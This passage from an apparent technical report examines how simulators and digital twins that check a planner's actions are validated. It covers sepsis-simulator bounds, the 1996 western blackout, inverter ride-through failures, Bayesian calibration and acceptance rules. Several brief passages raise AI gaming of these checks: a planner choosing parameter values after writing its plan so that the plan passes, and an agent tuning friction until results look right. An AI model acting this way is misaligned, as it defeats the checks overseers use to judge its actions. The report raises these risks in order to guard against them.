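The true average, which is the average outcome if the action were taken every time, must lie in this range whatever the operators' reasons were. For example, suppose the outcome is 1 if the equipment overheats and 0 if it does not. If operators moved the load on 80% of comparable occasions and 5% of those moves overheated the equipment, the true rate of overheating lies between 4% and 24%. A twin that predicts 1% is therefore wrong, but one that predicts 5% passes the test even though the true rate might be 24%. If operators had made the move on only 10% of occasions, the range would run from 0.5% to 90.5% and would rule out very few predictions.

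Cornish and colleagues extended the bound to sequences of actions. They follow each logged case for as long as the operators kept to the sequence under test, and assume the most extreme possible outcomes for cases where the operators departed from it. This lets them test the twin on narrower groups, such as patients whose blood pressure had already risen, for whom the range is often tighter. They refute a prediction only if it lies outside the range by more than chance could explain.

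They tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. The actions were hourly doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, over the first four hours of care. They used 583 patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about Pulse's accuracy and another 11,094 patients to test them. The tests refuted 85 hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of even one false refutation. Pulse's chloride levels and skin temperatures were consistently too low, and its sodium and glucose levels too high. Manski's original bound, which cannot use what happened to a patient during treatment, refuted only 22 of 690 hypotheses.

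A plain comparison with the records would have been misleading in some cases. The test refuted Pulse's bicarbonate levels for one group of patients even though they were close to the recorded levels, but did not refute them for another group where they were further away.

It is unclear from the refutations what is wrong with Pulse. The version in the study let users set only seven starting values, including age, heart rate and blood pressure, and used defaults for the rest. All but two of the 85 refutations concern quantities that started from defaults, so much of the mismatch may come from the starting state rather than the equations. The absence of a refutation does not show that Pulse is accurate either. None of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate failed, but this may only be because the ranges were wide.

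A bigger drawback for safety work is that the study cut off each quantity at roughly its 20th and 80th percentiles to give it a minimum and a maximum, so the tests hardly covered extreme values. Engineers at a plant could avoid this by testing whether a limit was crossed, as in the overheating example. They would still have to assume, as Cornish and colleagues do, that the system behaves after deployment as it did when the log was made.

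### The western blackout of August 1996

Power grids offer some of the best evidence on simulator error, because engineers record large disturbances and later try to reproduce them in simulation. On 10 August 1996, a power line in Oregon sagged close to a tree and tripped. Five minutes later, generators at the McNary dam began to trip, and power started to swing between the north and south of the western North American grid. The swings grew for about a minute until the lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The grid broke into four parts, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

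In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) replayed the outage in simulation at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission network in the Northwest. They set the simulated power flows to match control-room data from just before the final stage of the outage, then applied the recorded sequence of failures. They compared the simulated and recorded frequency and damping of the swings, average voltages and flows, behaviour of a long direct-current line to Los Angeles, and differences in the swings from place to place.

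Damping measures how quickly a swing dies out, and a negative value means that the swing grows. The recorded damping was near zero at first, then −2.66%, and −7.62% shortly before the break-up. The standard planning model, which the region's utilities had assembled from their own data, showed swings that died out. It also showed no decline in voltage, and its frequency fell only 60% as far as the real frequency did. If planners had used that model to check whether the grid could survive the loss of the McNary generators, the grid would have passed.

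Several of the errors were structural. The model oversimplified the direct-current line, which in reality had begun to swing with the rest of the grid. It also left out the automatic system that raised output at three dams after McNary failed, which put more strain on the lines. Kosterev and colleagues corrected both errors, switched off the simulated speed controls of large steam generators, which in practice often respond too slowly to help, and modelled the voltage controls of dams on the lower Columbia River. The simulated swings still died out too quickly. They then replaced part of the simulated demand with electric motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps, and the damping was 0, −2.62% and −6.35%.

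The simulation now closely matches the recording, but that recording is of the same event that guided the changes. Modellers with this many assumptions to adjust can match one recording for partly wrong reasons, and they can find out whether they did only by testing the model against other disturbances. The utilities adopted the changes on an interim basis.

The western grid organisation then required tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results to check the models, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Engineers also stopped relying on accidents for data. *Thirty Years after 1996* (Trudnowski, 2026) recounts that the Bonneville Power Administration has for over two decades deliberately disturbed the grid by small amounts and measured how it swings. Because engineers choose when to run these tests, the results are less open to confounding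 than a log of operators' responses to trouble. Measurements have also changed engineers' understanding of the grid. In 1996, they knew of two north–south patterns of swinging and mostly thought the slower one was more troublesome. They now know that the faster one is, and have since found an east–west pattern.

### Solar, wind and battery plants

The same problem has since occurred on a larger scale in newer power plants that feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose behaviour depends largely on software. These include solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines. When a short circuit elsewhere briefly disturbs the voltage, these plants should stay connected and recover, or "ride through", but they have often shut down or cut their output.

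The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main grids, has studied ten large events of this kind since 2016. NERC (2025) puts the total loss at nearly 15,000 MW, about two-thirds of it between 2020 and 2024. NERC's alert of 20 May 2025, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, puts it at more than 15,000 MW. According to the alert, planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them in its own later studies.

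The second failure, not reproducing an event after it has happened, is more serious. A planning study can miss an event because nobody simulated that fault. In a study after the event, engineers know which fault occurred and what the grid was doing at the time, so a failure to reproduce it is much stronger evidence that the models are wrong. One of the events took place near Odessa, Texas, in 2022. Shattuck, in *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, reports that the plants studied there had a combined output of about 1,700 MW and that none of their models, including detailed ones that follow the electrical waveform, recreated what the plant did. An AI planner that tested its actions on those models would have received the same wrong predictions.

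One cause is that the models' settings differ from the plants'. NERC asked owners for the settings in the field and compared them with the model files for 150 plants. The table gives the share of cases in which they matched.

| Setting | Match with the owner's model file | Match with the model of the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in grid frequency | 87% | 87% |
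| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 42% | 35% |
| How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| Voltage at which it enters low-voltage ride-through | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which it enters high-voltage ride-through | 52% | 37% |

The models agreed much better with each other than with the plants. For low-voltage ride-through, the model setting that owners reported matched their model file 93% of the time. Comparing one model with another would therefore have exposed few of the errors. Some mismatches between model and plant may come from mistakes in the reported field settings, since many owners did not have the data at hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form.

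Other causes lie in the plants. About two-thirds of the protection settings did not use the full capability of the inverters, so plants could disconnect before their equipment required it. In an earlier survey, NERC (2023) found about 5,200 MW of plants with protection settings inside the range of voltages and frequencies where, under its standard, they should not trip. *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from the regional reliability body MRO, adds that manufacturers designed the equipment without adequate specifications of what the wider grid needed from it. In Texas, ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that individual wind turbines tripped for many different reasons and that faulty frequency measurements led plant controllers to interfere with turbines and inverters. If a model does not represent the part that tripped, its error is structural.

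NERC's alert calls for four actions:

- Grid companies should publish exactly how plants must behave during and after a disturbance.
- Planners should demand evidence that each model matches measured responses of the equipment, and that its parameters match the settings on site.
- Grid companies and planners should compare the plants already in operation with their models and correct what they find.
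- Owners should keep their models accurate for the life of the plant, and check that software updates have not reset controls to factory values.

Owners, grid companies and planners had to report their progress by 18 August 2025, but the alert imposes no penalty for failing to carry out the actions. ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, reported that its ride-through events in 2025 each stayed below 500 MW. These events were much smaller than the Odessa event, but their size measures how the plants behaved. Better equipment settings or milder faults could have reduced it even if the models remained as inaccurate as before.

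## Estimating uncertain simulator parameters

Some of the errors that NERC found are easy to correct once noticed, because an engineer can copy the setting from the plant's controller into the model. Engineers can't read the standby cooler's heat-transfer coefficient directly, so they have to infer it by finding the value that makes the simulator agree with measurements of the equipment. This process, called calibration, usually makes a simulation check more accurate, but it can produce a wrong value that fits every measurement so far and fails when conditions change.

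### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian calibration starts from a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each parameter value before anyone has measured the equipment. For the cooler, the similar units supply one: a bell curve centred on 1.00 kW/K with a standard deviation of 0.05. The likelihood is the probability of getting the actual measurements if a particular parameter value were true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior distribution, the probabilities after the measurements:

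posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(data given θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the products still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose engineers put 60 kW on the cooler, with every instrument in good order. The true coefficient is 0.90, so the equipment settles at 86.7 °C. The thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.85 °C, which on this occasion happens to be zero. Taken alone, the reading implies a coefficient of 60 ÷ 66.7, or 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. That is half the spread of the prior, and weights go by the inverse square of the spread, so the measurement counts four times as much:

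(1.00 + 4 × 0.90) ÷ 5 = 0.92

The posterior has its centre at 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

Engineers often skip these steps and use the best-fit value, here 0.90. That value is exactly right only because the thermometer's error happened to be zero, which the engineers can't know. A best-fit value looks the same whether it comes from one reading or a thousand, so engineers need the posterior to see the remaining uncertainty. Coefficients within two standard deviations of 0.92 give temperatures from 108 to 117 °C at 85 kW, which could be below or above the 110 °C limit.

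### Simulators with no usable likelihood

The cooler's likelihood is a simple bell curve around the predicted temperature, but for many simulators nobody can write the likelihood down. A road traffic simulation, for example, can produce an outcome for any parameter values, but it can't give the probability of that outcome because it contains thousands of random events. Simulation-based inference methods instead estimate the posterior by running the simulator many times.

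Approximate Bayesian computation is one of the simplest methods. The computer draws a parameter value from the prior, runs the simulator with its random elements, and keeps the value only if the output is close to the real measurement. If it drew 10,000 coefficients for the cooler and kept those whose simulated reading fell within 0.5 °C of the measured 86.7 °C, about 200 would remain, with an average near 0.92. A smaller tolerance brings the distribution of kept values closer to the true posterior but discards more runs. If the output is a long record instead of a single number, almost no run will match the measured record, so engineers compare summaries such as the average and the peak. Any parameter that the summaries don't reflect stays as uncertain as before.

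Newer methods train a neural network on pairs of parameter values and simulated outputs. The trained network returns a posterior for a new measurement almost immediately, which suits a digital twin that needs frequent updates. But because the network is trained only on simulated data, it will still return a posterior when the real plant behaves in a way that no simulation did, and that posterior may be narrow and wrong.

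All of these methods, like the calculation for the cooler, assume that the simulator is right for some value of its parameters.

### The discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dropped that assumption. They wanted predictions that allowed for the remaining doubt about the parameters and also corrected for faults in the simulator itself, and they tried their method on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In its usual form, the model is

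z(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement taken under conditions x, such as a given load, and η is the simulator's output at the right parameter values θ. The discrepancy δ is the structural error, for example from the formula ignoring heat that escapes through the cooler's casing. The noise ε is the error in an individual reading. Repeating a test at the same load averages out ε but leaves δ unchanged.

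Because the shape of δ is not known in advance, Kennedy and O'Hagan represent it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves that take similar values under similar conditions. The modeller chooses how large δ is likely to be and how quickly it can vary. The calculation then gives a joint posterior for θ and δ. To predict the result under new conditions, the modeller adds δ to the simulator's output for θ.

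### Two explanations for the same data

The data reveal only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy. Any value of the parameter θ can therefore fit perfectly if the discrepancy is taken to be reality minus the simulator's output at that value. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, points out that even unlimited measurements would not identify θ, because they would show exactly how the system behaves within the tested range but not how to divide that behaviour between the parameter and the discrepancy. Statisticians call this confounding. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) explains that it also affects simulators with random outputs.

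Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) demonstrated the problem in *Learning about physical parameters* with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line, βx. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces

0.65x ÷ (1 + 0.05x)

The physical parameter β is the efficiency at very low effort, and its true value is 0.65. O'Hagan's slides show the effect of leaving the discrepancy out of the calibration. The table gives the estimates, with posterior standard deviations in brackets.

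| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value lies three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91. The extra data reduced the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. The error would have been hard to spot on a plot because, as O'Hagan notes, it takes a lot of data to see any curve in the machine's output.

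His other example is closer to a simulation check. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium does, and the simulator gets the shape of the cooling slightly wrong. The object's true peak is 12.17 degrees. Calibrated on 91 observations from the first part of the warming, the simulator predicts a peak of 19.42, which would block many safe actions. Calibrated on 91 observations that span the peak, it predicts 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the limit were 12, the check would pass the action with apparent confidence, even though the object would exceed the limit.

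Adding a discrepancy term to the machine's calibration partly helped. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer converged on a wrong value, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the tested range, were accurate and improved with more data. At an effort of 6, more data did not improve predictions, because all of it came from efforts below 4.

### Prior knowledge of the error

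Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only when they gave the discrepancy a realistic prior. They required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to slope downward at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These constraints describe friction that is negligible at low effort and takes a growing share of the work as effort increases.

This remedy requires knowing the form of the simulator's error before estimating the parameter. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes from an example that nothing else reduces the bias. An engineer could work out the form of the machine's error from what friction does, but when a power grid model fails to reproduce a blackout, usually nobody knows what mechanism is missing. A mistaken prior is also harmful, since the same constraints would push β to a wrong value if the real machine lost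 work even at the lowest efforts. Predictions beyond the tested range require still more knowledge, because the engineer must know how the error behaves where there are no data. When measurements are scarce, the prior may have to come from specialists' judgement, a method covered in the *Discussion* of expert assessment in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a program that builds surrogates.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes two ways around this problem. One defines the right parameter value as the one that brings the simulator closest to reality over a chosen range. The other allows only discrepancies that changing the parameter could not reproduce. Both give a single answer, but for the machine that answer would be 0.565 over efforts up to 4 and 0.529 over efforts from 2 to 6, the same values that calibration gave without a discrepancy term. These values are the slopes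 of the best-fitting lines for those ranges, and neither is the machine's efficiency.

Measuring several outputs that depend on the same parameter can help more, as *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) reports, because a wrong value would then have to fit all of them to go unnoticed. *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* of a textbook on surrogates describes history matching as a more hands-on alternative. This method rules out every parameter value whose predictions lie too far from the measurements, after allowing for noise and a stated amount of structural error, rather than looking for a best value. Sometimes no value remains, which means the simulator is worse than the engineers had assumed.

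How much the confounding matters depends on what the simulator is used to check. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, found that the Kennedy-O'Hagan method can give unreasonable parameter values and still predict the system's response well. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) calls the method a gold standard for prediction between tested conditions, but warns that the prior on the discrepancy may influence the parameter estimate however much data engineers collect. A check can work with a wrong coefficient if it only covers familiar loads. But planners are useful in emergencies partly because they propose actions that nobody has tried, and the wrong coefficient matters when checking those actions.

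### A faulty heat meter

An instrument error can distort calibration, just as a missing mechanism can. Suppose the standby cooler's heat meter reads 60 kW when only 57 kW is flowing. The true coefficient is 0.90, so the equipment settles at 83.3 °C. Dividing the metered 60 kW by the 63.3 °C temperature rise gives a calibrated coefficient of 0.947. With that value, the simulator predicts 109.7 °C at 85 kW, and the move passes with 0.3 °C to spare.

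Repeating the test does not expose the error. If the meter reads 5% too high at every load, a coefficient of 0.947 fits every load perfectly. After a hundred readings, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.0025, and the true coefficient is 19 standard deviations from the estimate. The predictions are correct as long as the meter keeps the same fault, because a reading of 85 kW then means a real load of about 81 kW, which does settle at the predicted 109.7 °C.

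Then a technician repairs the meter. A reading of 85 kW is now accurate, and the equipment reaches 114.4 °C. After this routine repair, the simulator falsely accepts a plan that it correctly accepted before, although neither the simulator nor the cooler has changed.

A discrepancy term would not have prevented this by itself. It could have kept 0.90 as a plausible value, with a discrepancy of −3.3 °C at 60 kW accounting for the difference. But if that discrepancy grows in proportion to the load, it reaches −4.7 °C at 85 kW, and the prediction is again 109.7 °C. Engineers would get the right answer after the repair only if they knew the discrepancy came from the meter and removed it. A separate estimate of the heat, from the flow and warming of the cooling water, would have pointed to the meter from the start.

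### Parameters that compensate for each other

The meter can also go into the simulator as a second unknown, the ratio s of true heat to metered heat:

temperature = 20 °C + s × reading ÷ coefficient

The tests determine only the ratio of the coefficient to s, so a coefficient of 0.947 with s = 1 fits exactly as well as 0.90 with s = 0.95. Parameters like these are correlated in the posterior because a change in one can cancel a change in the other. If s has a prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the posterior for the coefficient is centred near 0.97 with a standard deviation of about 0.034. This centre is further from the true value than 0.947 was, but the distribution now reaches down to about 0.90 at two standard deviations, so engineers can at least see the danger. If they recorded the two uncertainties separately and ignored the correlation, they would lose what the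 tests established about the ratio.

In larger simulators these combinations are harder to see. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) finds them with a sensitivity matrix, a table of how much each predicted measurement changes when each parameter changes. If changes in two parameters always have proportional effects, no test in the table can distinguish them. A language model proposes the equations, and ordinary code examines the matrix, lists the combinations of parameters that the data cannot separate and ranks experiments that might separate them. The initial data were enough to identify the parameters in 60 of 62 small systems of equations. One of the other two needed only a test from another starting state. For the last, an electrical circuit, the code certified that no permitted experiment would help. The certificate covers only the kinds of experiment that the user has listed, so for the cooler it would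 miss the cooling-water measurement unless the user had included it.

### Drift

A coefficient can also change after calibration as fouling builds up and pumps wear, so the estimate goes out of date. Chen and colleagues distinguish calibration outside operation from updating during operation, and argue that a twin used to make decisions needs continual updating and checks for drift.

Engineers usually update an estimate by using the last posterior as the new prior, widened to allow for change since the last measurement. Suppose the posterior for the cooler's coefficient still has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.022, but fouling has lowered the true value to 0.85. A new test with a properly working meter gives 0.85, with the same precision as before. If the engineers treat the coefficient as constant, the old data outweigh the new and the estimate falls only to 0.89. The check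 then predicts 108.9 °C for a load of 79 kW and passes the load, although the equipment would reach 112.9 °C. If they first add a standard deviation of 0.04 to the prior for possible fouling, the estimate falls to 0.87 and the check rejects the load.

Widening has its own drawback, since an estimate that responds quickly to fouling also responds quickly to noise, or to a meter going out of adjustment. Structural error can also look like drift. Moving O'Hagan's machine from efforts below 4 to efforts between 2 and 6 would lower the fitted efficiency from 0.565 to 0.529 without any wear. A twin that keeps retuning itself will have small residuals in each period, so engineers should watch how the parameters change over time as well as the fit.

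### Language models that set the parameters

In 2026, several groups used language models to calibrate simulators. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter language model, run on their own workstation, to fit a simulation of anal cancer. The language model had to estimate the yearly chance that a pre-cancerous lesion regresses in each of ten age groups. At each step it received its past guesses and the residual for each age group, then proposed a new guess with a reason. A separate program ran the simulation. After 16 runs, the median error was about 27 times lower than that of a standard optimisation method after 110 runs.

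Without further constraints, the fitted probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes no clinical sense, even though the simulated cancer rates closely matched the target. The conventional methods produced similar jumps, so the cause was the estimation problem rather than the language model. When Gómez-Guillén and colleagues required that the probability never rise with age, the jumps disappeared and the language model's error was about the same as the optimiser's.

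Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, had seven language models each calibrate a simulation of sand under compression three times. The models had to set four parameters so that stiffness came within 25% of a laboratory result, peak strength within 10%, and the rate of swelling within 0.10. Twenty of the 21 sessions succeeded. Han and colleagues stress that 19 of the final parameter sets lie in one small region. But contact stiffness varies by a factor of 2.6 within that region, and one successful session lies outside it, with a sliding friction of 0.90 where the others found between 0.42 and 0.57. The successful parameter sets could therefore produce different predictions for behavior that the test did not score, such as how the sand behaves after its peak strength. The 21 sessions also do not amount to a posterior, because each agent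 was instructed to stop at the first acceptable fit.

Similarly, two successful runs in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (2026) fit the data by adjusting different parameters. The agent usually changed two to five parameters and left the rest at their defaults, so a reader of the final values could mistake an unchanged default for a calibrated value.

Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, had agents adjust the inputs and mixing intensity of a simulated container. He warns that such adjustments can seem plausible but be physically invalid where the simulator oversimplifies, and therefore asks for tests on real equipment. The risk is greater if the same planner sets the parameters and proposes the actions. When the cooler's meter is in doubt, the 85 kW move passes with one pair of parameter values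 and fails with an equally good pair. A planner that can choose between the pairs after writing its plan can make the plan pass. A separate program should therefore fix the parameter values before it sees any proposal.

### What to record

Another engineer can check a set of parameter values without repeating the language model's search. It is enough to run the simulator again at those values and compare the result with the data. Han and colleagues did this: they recomputed every score with a script that the agents had not modified, and reran the accepted set from each of their two main sessions, which reproduced the recorded curves exactly. They also published the complete logs. To make such a check possible, a system that sets parameters should record:

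- the raw measurements, the instruments they came from, when each instrument was last calibrated or repaired, and which data it held back for testing;
- the simulator's version, settings, starting state and random seeds;
- the definition and unit of each parameter, its permitted range or prior, and whether the system fitted it or left it at a default;
- the allowance for structural error and the reasons for it;
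- every set of values tried, including failed runs, with the residuals and the scoring rule;
- other sets of values that fit about as well, and the range of conditions that the data cover.

Parameter definitions need checking because they can differ even between programs that do the same job. For two spheres of equal size, a rolling friction of 0.7 in one of the programs that Han and colleagues used is equivalent to 0.35 in the other. Failed runs matter because they may reveal a fault in the set-up that later changes to parameter values could have hidden. In one session, the first simulated sand was five times too strong. The agent found that the side walls had hit a speed limit and discarded the run. A less careful agent might have lowered the friction until the strength looked right.

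Gómez-Guillén and colleagues also keep the language model's stated reason for each guess. These reasons can help show where a search went wrong, but a persuasive reason is not evidence that a value is correct. Reproducing the search requires the same model weights and deterministic sampling, which a company hosting the model online may not guarantee, so the log should name the exact model version and include the prompts.

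For the cooler, the most useful log entry would be which heat meter was used. When the technician repairs that meter, anyone with the log can see that the value of 0.947 came from it and withdraw the value before the next check.

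## Carrying parameter uncertainty into the verdict

Calibration leaves engineers with a range of plausible coefficients for the standby cooler, but the check must return one verdict on each load. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied uncertainty and decision-making separately. An acceptance rule connects them by turning a spread of predicted outcomes into a yes or a no. The choice of rule matters because two rules can give opposite verdicts with the same simulator and data.

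### Five acceptance rules

Suppose nobody has tested the cooler yet, so engineers use the prior from similar units, centred on 1.00 kW/K with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table compares five rules, where T is the temperature the equipment settles at.

| Rule | Accepts a load if | Largest load accepted | Chance of overheating at that load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | T is at most 110 °C for a coefficient of 1.00 | 90.0 kW | 50% |
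| Average | the mean of T is at most 110 °C | 89.8 kW | 48% |
| Probability limit | the chance that T exceeds 110 °C is at most 5% | 82.6 kW | 5% |
| Tail average | the mean of the hottest 5% of outcomes is at most 110 °C | 80.7 kW | 1.9% |
| Worst case | T is at most 110 °C for every coefficient within three standard deviations | 76.5 kW | 0.1% |

The nominal rule passes the 85 kW move, but about 13% of similar coolers would let the equipment overheat because their coefficient is below 0.944, which is 1.11 standard deviations below the centre. To keep this risk to 5%, engineers find the coefficient that only 5% of coolers fall below, 1.00 − 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.918, and multiply it by the permitted rise of 90 °C to get a limit of 82.6 kW. The worst case uses a coefficient of 0.85, which gives a limit of 76.5 kW.

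Averaging the temperature hardly changes the nominal verdict, because cool outcomes offset hot ones. At 85 kW the mean is 105.2 °C, 0.2 °C above the nominal prediction. An average suits quantities that add up over time, such as energy costs, but crossing a limit even once can wreck the equipment.

*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) averages a risk score instead. Its filter checks a plan for two simulated robot arms that hand a box to each other when the box's mass and friction are uncertain. The filter first simulates the whole plan with nominal values and finds the moments when the box is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit. It then recalculates only those moments for a 48 × 48 grid of masses and frictions. It scores each result from 0 (safe) to 1 (failure) and passes the plan if the probability-weighted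 average score is below a tolerance at every one of those moments.

This saves a lot of computing, but it has two weaknesses. First, the average can hide a risk of failure. If 90% of the probability has a score of 0.3 and the other 10% has a score of 1, the average is 0.37, so a tolerance of 0.4 would pass a plan with a 10% chance of failure. Second, each recalculation starts from the nominal state, so it leaves out how a heavier box would have affected the grip earlier in the plan. The planner in *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) also averages over samples of possible environments, but it adds a penalty when its models predict different results.

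A probability limit depends on how often the equipment overheats but not by how much, so an outcome of 111 °C counts the same as one of 150 °C. The tail average, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, also reflects severity.

The worst-case rule requires a bounded range of values, but a bell curve has no bounds. Extending the range to four standard deviations would lower the largest accepted load from 76.5 to 72 kW. The cooler's worst coefficient is always the lowest one, but in other systems the worst value can lie inside the range, where testing only the two ends would miss it. With many parameters, the worst combination may be so improbable that guarding against it means rejecting nearly every plan.

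This cooler has a true coefficient of 0.90 and can handle 81 kW. The 5% rule would falsely accept a load of 82 kW, which takes the equipment to 111.1 °C. The rule has still worked as designed, since it allows up to one cooler in twenty to overheat. The worst-case rule would avoid that mistake but would falsely reject every load between 76.5 and 81 kW.

Measurements bring the rules closer together. After the 60 kW test with sound instruments, the coefficient had a posterior mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.022, which puts the chance of overheating at 85 kW at 86%. The largest accepted load is 82.8 kW under the nominal rule, 79.5 kW under the 5% limit and 76.8 kW under the worst case. The gap between the most and least cautious of these rules shrinks from 13.5 to 6 kW, but the nominal rule still accepts loads that this cooler can't handle.

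### Sampling the parameters

The cooler's formula is simple enough that engineers can work out these limits by hand. For most simulators, they instead draw a complete set of parameter values from the posterior, run the simulator with it, record whether the run crossed any limit, and repeat. They must draw correlated parameters, such as the cooler's coefficient and the heat meter's error, together, because drawing them separately would produce many sets that contradict the test data.

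In *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026) measured how much sampling improves decisions. A simulated robot arm had to put down objects without making anything tip over or slide. One digital twin used a single value for each object's mass, friction and other properties. The other drew four sets of values for each possible position and counted how many led to a collapse. The robot then chose the nearest of the positions with the lowest predicted risk.

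| Type of failure | Single values | Four sampled sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping (360 paired trials) | 25.8% | 18.3% |
| Sliding (179 paired trials) | 16.2% | 11.7% |

The gain came from the graded estimate of risk. Hu and colleagues ran a separate test in which they dropped objects without the arm. When they reduced the sampled estimate to "safe" or "unsafe", the twin did no better than one with single parameter values.

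A fixed margin prevented tipping better than sampling did. In the drop test, when objects landed exactly where intended, tipping failures fell to zero if the single-value twin also avoided every position within 10 mm of a predicted collapse, compared with 36.2% for the sampled twin. But the margin did not reduce sliding, which depends on friction. Only sampling the friction did. Hu and colleagues used different physics programs to predict and to score the outcomes, so the trials included some mismatch, but they have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

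Four draws are also too few to enforce a strict limit. An action with a 13% chance of failure passes all four draws 56% of the time. In the drop test, increasing the draws from 4 to 16 reduced tipping failures from 36.2% to 15.3%.

### The 59-run rule

Engineers can calculate how many runs they need to support a given claim. Suppose fewer than 95% of the cases drawn from the parameter distribution are safe. Each independent run then stays within the limit with a probability below 0.95, and the chance that n runs all do so is below 0.95 to the power n. For 59 runs,

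0.95^59 = 0.0485,

which is just under 5%, while 58 runs would give 0.051. If all 59 runs stay within the limit, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases are safe. For a required safe share γ and confidence β, the number of runs must satisfy

n ≥ ln(1 − β) ÷ ln γ.

Raising the safe share to 99% at the same confidence takes 299 runs. The formula does not include the number of uncertain parameters, so a reactor simulator with fifty of them needs no more runs than the cooler.

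The 95% confidence describes the procedure, so it does not mean that a particular action that passed has a 95% chance of being safe. If engineers repeatedly applied the procedure to actions that fall short of the 95% standard, fewer than one series in twenty would pass.

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying method in 1941. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. The method's advantage, according to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), is that it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Reactor analysts had long simulated a deliberately unfavourable situation and argued that any real one must be safer. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety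 analysis of complex systems* contrasts this conservative approach with "best estimate" analysis, which simulates realistic conditions and then allows for the possible error. In such an analysis, engineers can take the highest temperature in 59 runs as an upper bound on the temperature that 95% of cases stay below.

*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) mainly objects that this highest temperature can change considerably if engineers repeat the runs. At 80 kW, a cooler drawn from the family of similar units has only a 1.3% chance of overheating, well within a 5% limit. Yet the highest temperature in a series of 59 runs could easily be anywhere from 107 to 115 °C, and only 46% of such series would pass. The rule often rejects good actions in this way, although it seldom accepts a bad one. Allowing one failure in 93 runs supports the same claim and would pass the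 80 kW load 65% of the time.

Pál and Makai warn in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that the formula changes when two or more outputs have limits and engineers want a bound on each. If engineers only need a verdict, 59 runs are still enough, provided a run counts as a failure when any output crosses its limit.

The rule applies only to the parameter distribution that engineers assumed. If they sampled from the narrow posterior around 0.947 that the faulty heat meter produced, a load of 84 kW would almost certainly pass a million runs in a row. The same load would heat the equipment to 113.3 °C after the meter's repair. More runs cannot correct a wrong distribution or reveal a mechanism that the simulator lacks.

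The formula also assumes that engineers settled on the action before drawing the samples. If they adjust a controller until all 59 runs pass, they have fitted it to those runs. *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (Kong, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for such adjustment and applies it to a simulated spacecraft landing under uncertain gravity. The program designs a controller with a simplified model, tests it on a fixed set of runs of the full simulator, uses the run with the worst violation to tighten the design constraints, and repeats. The guarantee weakens as more runs are used this way. With 600 runs, the program certified that at most 4.9% of landings would violate the requirements. The simplified model alone had underestimated the violation rate by a factor of about two.

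### Redrawing a fixed parameter

A common programming error is to draw a new value for the cooler's coefficient at every time step instead of once per run.

Suppose the simulator applies the 85 kW load for five hours, and the equipment closes 63% of the gap to its final temperature every 30 minutes. If each run keeps its coefficient, about 13% of runs overheat. If the simulator redraws the coefficient every minute, high and low values cancel out before the equipment has time to respond. The temperature settles near 105.2 °C with a standard deviation of about 0.6 °C. Practically no run reaches 110 °C, so the check misses the 13% chance that the action will overheat the equipment.

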